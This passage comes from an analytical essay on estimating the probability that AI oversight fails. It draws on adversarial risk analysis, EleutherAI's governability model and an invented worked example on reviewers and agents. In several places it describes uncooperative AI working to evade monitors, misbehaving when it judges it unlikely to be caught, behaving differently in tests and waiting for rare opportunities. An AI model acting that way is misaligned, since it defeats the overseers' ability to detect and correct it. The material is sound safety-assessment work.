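If the attacker learns through research that B would fail, they switch to the undefended plan A. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means listing the possibilities and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In this example, the robust choice is to defend both plans lightly, which gives a worst case of 14.4 instead of 34.2. If the attacker turns out to know nothing more, this choice results in an extra loss of 6.

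By their own numbers, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% in the last row, although they also say that the defender is safest there because the attacker sometimes finds that neither plan would work and does not attack. Attacks become less frequent, but the attacker makes only those that will succeed. A better-informed AI system could likewise misbehave less often but succeed more often.

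Past records can mislead for a similar reason. In another invented case, skilled attackers made nearly all the type A attempts. Type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time overall and type B attacks only 11%, so a defender relying on those totals would strengthen the defences against A. But both groups did better with B. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and unskilled attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If the stronger defences pushed both groups towards B, their success rates would roughly double. An AI assessor who ranks oversight channels by recorded miss rates could make the same mistake if more capable systems have mostly used one channel.

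Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the general claim, but their examples do not show how often the formula leads to bad advice in practice. Robust optimisation also protects only against possibilities that someone thought to list.

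### Modelling the choice

Other analysts kept the probabilities but derived them from the adversary's decision. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) contrasted natural hazards with adversaries who observe a defender's weaknesses and adapt. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell said that treating adversaries' decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate those risks.

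Standard game theory assumes that each side knows the other's goals, beliefs and options. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic when both sides are hiding information. In their method, the defender describes the attacker's possible goals and beliefs with probability distributions. A computer draws one set of goals and beliefs, works out which action would be best for the attacker, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an action is best is the defender's estimate of the probability that the attacker will choose it. Since the attacker's choice may depend on what the defender is expected to do, the defender may have to model the attacker's model of the defender, and so on. The recursion stops when the defender has no more information to add.

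An AI assessor could use the same procedure to estimate P(M). Suppose a system behaves as if it gains 1 unit from misbehaviour that nobody notices and loses K units if someone catches it. It misbehaves when q > (1 − q)K, where q is its chance of escaping notice. The assessor doesn't know K, so it models K as lognormal with a median of 10 and a spread of 1.

| Chance of escaping notice | Probability of misbehaviour | Probability of uncaught misbehaviour |
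|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 18% | 14% |
| 90% | 46% | 41% |

In this invented example, reducing the chance of escape from 80% to 50% makes uncaught misbehaviour 27 times less likely, mostly through deterrence. An assessor who estimated P(M) under strong oversight and then held it constant while weakening the oversight would miss nearly all of the added risk. However, many kinds of misbehaviour, such as honest mistakes, involve no weighing of consequences. Unlike counterterrorism agencies, AI developers can run copies of their adversary in thousands of test situations, although a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

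Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several of these techniques to the same shipping-container screening examples. They found that judging an adversary's likely decisions directly is complex, and that the newer methods help by breaking the task into parts and showing how risk changes with the defence. Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016), in *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, proposed a simpler compromise. Their defender chooses the best option, but they assign probabilities to the attacker's choices under each possible defence, so the attacker need not choose optimally.

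That compromise fits easily into an interference model, because the assessor only has to estimate a separate load distribution for each oversight arrangement. Those distributions have to come from a model of the decision or from adversarial tests, since the interference integral cannot supply them. Red teaming, in which people play the attackers, provides some of the evidence. However, the National Academies pointed out in a review of terrorism risk that it reveals vulnerabilities but does not directly show how to divide money among defences.

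Choice can also help the overseers. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent that decides at each step whether to act or ask, and a human who decides whether to trust or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. In a simulated grid with dangerous squares, the agent learned to ask near danger, the human learned to oversee there, and the pair committed no safety violations. The paper also proves that greater autonomy cannot benefit the agent while harming the human. The proof requires the designer to set the rewards so that the two sides' interests move together, and it assumes that asking reduces the agent's reward. It therefore applies to a cooperative agent that needs to learn when to ask for help, but not to one whose interests conflict with its overseers'.

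### Feedback between AI and its monitors

Load and capacity can also change each other gradually. People increasingly depend on AI to monitor AI. If the systems that help with monitoring become less cooperative, people may lose the tools they need to notice the change. In 2026, the AI research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this process in *Dynamical models of AI governability*.

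EleutherAI's *A visual explainer* describes a model that divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps to produce successors that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour helps to produce successors that resist oversight and correction. A third pool, human labour, starts large but becomes less important over time because its size is fixed. Three further stocks represent the monitoring race: documented but unfixed problems, fixed problems, and ways for misbehaviour to go unobserved.

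Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. Before any fixes take effect, new uncooperative labour arrives at the rate

$$G = k(1 - u + h) + r\,u$$

The first term is leakage, in which people and cooperative AI produce uncooperative systems by accident. The second is self-propagation, in which uncooperative AI passes on its own traits. If existing fixes intercept a fraction O of this flow, and F is the total production of new labour, the uncooperative share changes according to

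$$u' = \gamma\left(\frac{(1 - O)\,G}{F} - u\right)$$

The rate γ is how quickly new systems replace old ones. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of the calendar, so a faster takeoff follows the same path in fewer months.

EleutherAI starts with an uncooperative share of 5%, because developers' own tests suggest that they observe misbehaviour about 2.5% of the time, and the central estimate is that monitoring covers half of it. Leakage, k, is 6.2%, and r is 1, so both pools propagate equally well. Fixes initially intercept about 28% of the uncooperative flow.

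On these assumptions, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk. When human labour has become negligible and the uncooperative share is 25%, every 100 units of new labour would include about 4.7 uncooperative units from leakage and 25 from self-propagation. By then, fixes intercept only 19% of this uncooperative flow, which leaves 24 units. Fixes also destroy some labour, reducing the total from 100 units to 96, so the uncooperative share stays at 25%.

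The interception rate falls because uncooperative labour works on evading the monitors, which lowers their coverage from 50% to about 34%. If coverage stayed at 50%, the same equations would settle at a share of about 16% instead of 25%. Load eroding capacity accounts for the difference of about nine percentage points.

Any one of the following changes would bring the long-run share below 10%.

| Change | Size needed |
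|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI labour | About half the central estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation | Uncooperative labour about 30% less effective than cooperative labour |
| More monitoring, or monitoring that turns out to be easier | About 3 times |
| Faster fixing of documented problems | About 6 times |

Even with extremely fast fixing, the uncooperative share stays near 8%, because people can fix only what they have observed. Changing the initial share or how well humans perform makes no difference in the long run.

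EleutherAI also drew seven uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. In 35% of these simulated worlds, the outcome was good, meaning that the uncooperative share stayed below 10%. The chance of a good outcome was 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's level when AI labour drew equal with human labour, and 29% if it was higher. But for every good path there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely, so low observed misbehaviour never guarantees a good outcome.

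Variation over time made the results worse, as a wider spread does in the interference model. When leakage and self-propagation fluctuated strongly, with occasional large jumps, the share of good outcomes fell from 35% to 20%. A temporary advantage for the uncooperative pool can lead to a permanent loss, but one for the cooperative pool adds little lasting safety.

EleutherAI acknowledges the model's weaknesses. It treats all the misbehaviour seen today as self-propagating, although most of it is not. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5%. The model also holds leakage and self-propagation constant, assumes that fixes never hit cooperative labour by mistake, and allows no change of policy when observed misbehaviour rises. Several important inputs have little evidence behind them. For example, the central estimate makes evasion twice as productive as monitoring,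 but EleutherAI has no strong reason to think the ratio is not 10. The model is least reliable when the uncooperative share is high, so the 25% is better read as "somewhere above the line" than as a forecast. The 35% depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose and is not a measured chance of a good outcome.

A more basic limitation is that the model measures amounts of labour, but harm may depend on a few actions. EleutherAI acknowledges that uncooperative systems might succeed even if only a very small fraction of their actions are uncooperative. A related discussion, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, assumes that systems do not start out waiting for rare opportunities, and argues that sufficiently good monitors would classify such waiting as uncooperative. If the monitors are not that good, a system that waits for such an opportunity could do great damage while the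 uncooperative share appeared to be safely below 10%.

An interference model can handle slow feedback if the assessor recalculates it often enough. On EleutherAI's central path, the uncooperative share reaches 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour, so quarterly estimates of load and capacity would probably be frequent enough. However, of the simulated worlds that ended with a share above 20%, the fastest 25% crossed 20% within about five months of AI labour equalling human labour, so an annual estimate would have been out of date before the next one was due.

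More frequent estimates would still not give the probability of a lasting loss of oversight. Each failure could make the next one more likely until people can no longer recover. Whether that happens depends on rates such as leakage and self-propagation, which the interference integral does not include. Estimating the probability of a lasting loss therefore also requires a dynamic model and far better measurements of those rates than anyone has now.

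## A worked estimate and what it can decide

Nobody has measured the rates needed to estimate a lasting loss of oversight, but the interference model can be used for narrower questions, such as whether a company's reviewers can keep up with its AI agents. The company and all the figures in this example are invented, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about any real team.

### The five inputs

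The company's agents carry out software tasks, and reviewers check each result before anyone uses it. The failure event is a missed error.

Load is the number of hours an expert would need to do the task. In the company's logs, the median is 4 hours and the logarithmic standard deviation is 1.0. About two-thirds of tasks would take an expert between 1.5 and 11 hours, and one in twelve would take more than 16. The company assumes at first that short and long tasks are equally likely to contain a serious fault.

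Capacity is the length of the longest task on which the reviewers would catch a serious planted fault. Its median, estimated from tests, is 32 hours. The random variation, β_R, is 0.6 and covers differences between reviewers and between faults. The knowledge uncertainty, β_U, is 0.8, because the company planted few faults in long tasks and its reviewers may have been unusually alert during the test. The company is 90% confident that the true median lies between 8.6 and 119 hours.

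Task length is an imperfect guide to how hard work is to check, but it is usable here because the company recorded the miss rate by task length. If length only loosely predicts how hard work is to check, β_R will be larger.

### From the inputs to a probability

Load and capacity are both lognormal, so the company works with logarithms. The gap between the two medians is

$$\ln\frac{32}{4} = 2.08$$

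If the true median capacity is exactly 32 hours, only random variation matters. The standard deviation of the margin is √(1.0² + 0.6²) = 1.17, so the reliability index is 2.08/1.17 = 1.78 and the failure probability is 3.7%.

To average over its uncertainty about the median, the company adds β_U as a third source of variance:

$$\bar P_f = \Phi\left(-\frac{2.08}{\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.8^2}}\right) = \Phi(-1.47) = 7.1\%$$

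To get a 90% range, it repeats the first calculation once with each end of its range for the median. A median of 119 hours gives a failure probability of 0.2%, and a median of 8.6 hours gives 26%.

The HCLPF is the load at which the company has 95% confidence that the reviewers miss at most 5% of faults. Here it is 32 × exp[−1.65 × (0.6 + 0.8)], or 3.2 hours. Although the median capacity is eight times the median load, 59% of tasks are longer than the HCLPF.

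### What the 7.1% means

The 7.1% is the chance that reviewers will be unable to catch a serious fault in a task that contains one. Suppose the agents complete 1,000 tasks a month and 2% of them contain a serious fault. Reviewers then face 20 serious faults a month and miss an average of 1.4, or about 17 a year. Some of those may crash a program and others may never have any effect, so the 7.1% is not the chance of harm, let alone of a catastrophe.

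In a month with 20 serious faults, the chance of missing at least one is 53%. Treating each fault as an independent 7.1% risk would give 77%, which is too high because the risk for all 20 depends on the same unknown team median.

The estimate also does not give the probability of losing control of the agents. The usual way to estimate such a probability is to divide a threat into steps and estimate the probability of each. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) concluded that this method fails at every stage for loss of control, because there is no established way to divide the path into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of what AI systems tend to do. They used qualitative methods instead, and one of the hazards they identified is a mismatch between a company's safeguards and the capabilities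 of the model it has deployed. An interference calculation can quantify that mismatch, but only for one well-defined event at a time.

### Choosing what to change

The company needs a limit to compare with the 7.1%. Suppose that it can tolerate one harmful incident a year from missed faults, and that about one missed fault in twelve causes harm. It can then tolerate 12 missed faults a year, which is 5% of the 240 serious faults it expects. The current average is above that limit.

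The next table compares four possible changes. For the last column, we assume that a task twice as long is twice as likely to contain a serious fault, instead of equally likely. This raises the median length of faulty tasks from 4 hours to 10.9.

| Change | Average failure probability | Top of the 90% range | Average if longer tasks have more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 26% | 22% |
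| Halve β_R (more consistent reviewers) | 5.7% | 23% | 21% |
| Halve β_U (better measurement) | 4.6% | 11% | 19% |
| Refuse tasks longer than 16 hours | 4.0% | 20% | 8% |
| Double the median capacity | 2.5% | 11% | 11% |

Further tests that halve β_U would lower the average failure probability to 4.6% only if the best estimate of the median stayed at 32 hours. Such tests have about a one-in-three chance of changing that estimate by a factor of two or more. Before running them, the company should still expect a failure probability of 7.1%, with a 53% chance that the new average will be below 5%. The tests would show whether the company needs to spend money on improving the reviewers, but would not themselves improve them.

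Refusing long tasks works because the 8% of tasks that take more than 16 hours account for almost half of the missed faults. The company could split those tasks into shorter ones instead, although reviewers might then miss faults in how the parts fit together.

The last column matters more than any of the proposed changes, because the company's first assumption about where faults occur may have made its estimate three times too low, and no option meets the 5% limit without that assumption. The company can easily check the assumption by looking up how long the tasks were in which it later found serious faults. Until then, it can be fairly confident that refusing long tasks or doubling capacity would help more than the other two changes, but it can't tell whether refusing long tasks is better than doubling capacity.

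### The same company a year later

Suppose the agents' tasks lengthen as fast as METR's time horizon has in recent figures, doubling every four months. The table shows the average failure probability both if the reviewers' capacity stays the same and if better tools double it every eight months.

| Months from now | Capacity stands still | Capacity doubles every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
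| 4 | 16% | 11% |
| 8 | 31% | 16% |
| 12 | 50% | 23% |

If capacity does not improve, the median task after a year takes 32 hours, the same as the median capacity, so the reviewers miss half of all serious faults. Even if capacity grows 2.8-fold over the year, the failure probability more than triples. The figures also assume that the company will be at least as certain about capacity in a year as it is now. If β_U grew to 1.2, the 23% would become 27%.

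Refusing tasks longer than 16 hours would still hold down the failure probability, but the limit would exclude 76% of the work in a year, up from 8% today. Managers would be under pressure to relax it just as the reviewers fell furthest behind.

### Targets borrowed from aircraft and reactors

Engels and colleagues cite two American safety standards as models for AI oversight: a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. In their own guidance, the regulators treat such numbers more cautiously than the comparison suggests.

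The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a much stricter limit for aircraft systems, about one in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition that could kill several people. One in 100,000 is roughly its limit for "major" failures, such as those that greatly increase the crew's workload or might injure passengers.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left a budget of one per ten million flight hours for systems. To avoid adding up every hazard, they later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate and that meeting them is not enough. Designers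 must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic.

An AI regulator could set a target in the same way, by choosing a tolerable rate of harm, deciding how much of it to allow for failures of oversight, and dividing that share among the kinds of failure. The company's 5% limit is a small example. The hard part is choosing the tolerable rate, which depends on how much risk people will accept.

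With 17 missed faults a year, the company could meet the nuclear figure of less than one catastrophe in 10,000 years only if each missed fault had less than a one-in-170,000 chance of causing one. If every missed fault were catastrophic, the reviewers would need a median capacity of about 4,200 expert hours to meet the target, or roughly two years of one person's work. That result would depend on the far tails of two distributions, which nobody could test. Where a missed fault could be catastrophic, the company needs a second safeguard that does not depend on the reviewers, such as a limit on what the agents can change. The FAA's rule against single failures leads to the same conclusion without any calculation.

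The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, which covers changes to licensed nuclear plants, is similarly flexible. Plant owners can normally propose a change that raises the frequency of core damage by up to one in 100,000 per year, but for an increase above one in a million they must show that the plant's total frequency is below one in 10,000. The guide describes these boundaries as indicative and "intentionally blurry". The NRC weighs the numbers together with safety margins and independent layers of protection. If it lacks confidence in an analysis, the owner can limit how widely the change applies.

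### Who sets the limit, and which figure to compare with it

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition doesn't specify an acceptable probability of such harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines one way to fill this gap. Developers would model the risks, and independent experts would audit the models. Before allowing deployment, regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance by policymakers and the public.

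Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they examined, from nuclear power to finance, combine probability limits with absolute requirements. They doubt that developers can yet give strong guarantees about the behaviour of AI models, whose inner workings are opaque. Limits on what a model can access, such as read-only access to a database, are easier to guarantee.

A regulator also has to decide which statistic must meet the limit. The NRC compares its guidelines with the mean, which for the company is 7.1% and would fail a 5% limit. A regulator who required only that compliance be more likely than not would approve the company, because there is a 58% chance that its true failure probability is below 5%. A regulator who used the 95th percentile, which is 26%, would reject it. To meet a 5% limit, the company would need a median capacity of 41 hours if the regulator used the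 mean and 102 hours if the regulator used the 95th percentile.

The mean is a reasonable choice for faults that people can repair, because the expected number of missed faults depends only on the mean. A high percentile is better for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as dismissing reviewers.

The mean also reflects only the uncertainty the analyst included. The NRC considers the mean adequate for uncertain inputs, but expects plant owners to test separately whether reasonable alternative assumptions would change the conclusion. The company's estimate would do poorly on such a test, because one plausible assumption about long tasks raises it from 7.1% to 22%.

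### Whether calculated failures match real ones

Structural engineers have calculated failure probabilities for decades and still disagree about whether they are frequencies or degrees of belief. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers often call these probabilities "nominal" or "notional" to stress that the values depend on a model and the available observations.

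The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists, treats calculated failure probabilities as degrees of belief. Its *Annex D* claims only that careful calculations should be right on average over many decisions, provided the judgements behind them are not systematically optimistic or pessimistic. The annex also says that its numbers leave out gross errors, such as a serious design mistake, and that these errors are a main reason why calculated probabilities differ from real failure rates.

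*Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) compares the two anyway. It collects calculated failure probabilities and recorded collapse rates for several kinds of structure, and divides the median of the first by the median of the second. A ratio above 1 means that structures collapse less often than engineers calculate.

| Type of structure | Median calculated probability ÷ median collapse frequency |
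|---|---|
| Buildings | 3.2 |
| Tunnels | 2.5 |
| Bridges | 1.7 |
| Retaining walls | 1.7 |
| Wind turbines | 1.3 |
| Dams | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power plants | 0.9 |

The agreement is only between medians. *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) found individual calculations for buildings that ranged from one in ten to one in ten billion billion per year. The median of such calculations can be close to the truth even when most of them are far from it. The two quantities also measure different things, since a calculated failure may mean that one beam exceeds its limit, which need not bring down the building.

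Most real structures fail less often than calculated, even though the calculations omit collapses caused by gross errors. Proske attributes the difference to "implicit safety" from cautious assumptions and quality control. This extra safety apparently more than offsets the errors, at least in countries with well-trained builders. Proske and Schmid point to high collapse rates in some developing countries, which others have often blamed on human error and poor training. They also note that building standards generally assume such errors don't occur.

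AI oversight has no comparable tradition of cautious design, so an assessor should not expect the omissions to cancel out. If the company's reviewers approve 5% of tasks without looking at them, the average failure probability rises from 7.1% to 12%. The bottom of the range rises from 0.2% to 5.2%, which is above the company's limit.

The company can check its estimate more easily than a bridge engineer can, by planting another 200 faults in tasks of typical length. But the estimate's 90% range allows anything from no misses to about 50, so the result would be more useful for updating the estimate than for testing the method. Testing the method would require estimates for many companies. If those estimates averaged 7% and the teams missed 15% of planted faults, the assessors' judgements would be too optimistic.

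### What AI risk modellers consider unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate catastrophic risks from AI, mainly from cyberattacks and from biological and other weapons. Its conclusions come from discussion and earlier literature, not from new tests, and some of its authors had developed the two methods it compares. Several of the problems it describes also affect the company's much simpler estimate.

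The main difficulty is validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its assumptions with randomised trials of how much AI helps novice hackers. Similarly, planted faults test the miss rate in an oversight estimate, but not how often a missed fault does harm.

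Participants also warned that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds, because each model covers only some of the ways harm could occur. The company's estimate has the same limitation, since it leaves out overload and late responses. Jackson and colleagues argue that a lower bound can still help rank safeguards, but that enforcing a limit may require an upper bound. The company could therefore use its table to choose between changes, but would need more cautious figures to show a regulator that it complied.

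Adding detail may not help. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. The company has five inputs and has assumed that none of them are correlated. Participants doubted that complex models were worthwhile when the data were so poor, because a detailed result can look more accurate than it is. They favoured comparing several simple models. If the models give different estimates of a risk but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, a decision-maker can still act.

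Participants generally preferred to update estimates after events such as the release of a much more capable model, rather than only on a fixed schedule. They also thought that an organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should not later audit it. Some proposed using AI models as a cheap substitute for human experts. The report describes this as promising but circular, because the systems being assessed would help estimate their own risks.

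### A checklist for other people's estimates

The table lists common mistakes in estimates of oversight failure and which way each usually pushes the result. "Too low" means the estimate makes oversight look safer than it is.

| What to check | Common mistake | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The failure event | Giving the rate per task when readers expect the rate per serious fault | Too low |
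| The scale | Subtracting two indices that nobody has calibrated against each other | Either direction |
| The load | Using all tasks when faults are more common in hard ones | Too low |
| The capacity | Using results from alert reviewers in a test | Too low |
| Uncertainty about capacity | Using only the best estimate of the median | Too low if the probability is small |
| The tails | Assuming thin tails beyond the tested range | Usually too low |
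| Human and technical lapses | Leaving out skipped reviews and monitor outages | Too low |
| Coverage | Counting one kind of failure and calling it the total | Too low |
| Correlation | Assuming that load and capacity are independent | Too low if heavy loads weaken reviewers; too high if help grows with load |
| Strategic choice | Assuming that misbehaviour occurs at random moments | Too low |
| The date | Using old figures while load grows faster than capacity | Too low |
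| Repeated occasions | Treating faults as independent when they share an unknown capacity | Too high for the chance of at least one failure |
| Caution | Choosing the worst plausible value at every step and calling the result an average | Too high |
| The meaning | Reading the chance of a missed fault as the chance of catastrophe | Too high |

Suppose a supplier says that only 0.1% of its AI-written work contains a serious fault that its reviewers missed. If 2% of the work contains a serious fault before review, the reviewers miss 5% of the serious faults. If the supplier used only its best estimate of capacity, and its spreads are like the company's, averaging over the uncertainty raises the share missed to 8.7%. If reviewers also approve one task in twenty without looking, the share rises to 13%, or more than one serious fault in eight. A buyer could uncover this possibility by asking how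 much of the work is faulty before review, whether the supplier accounted for uncertainty in its estimate, and how often reviewers approve work without looking.
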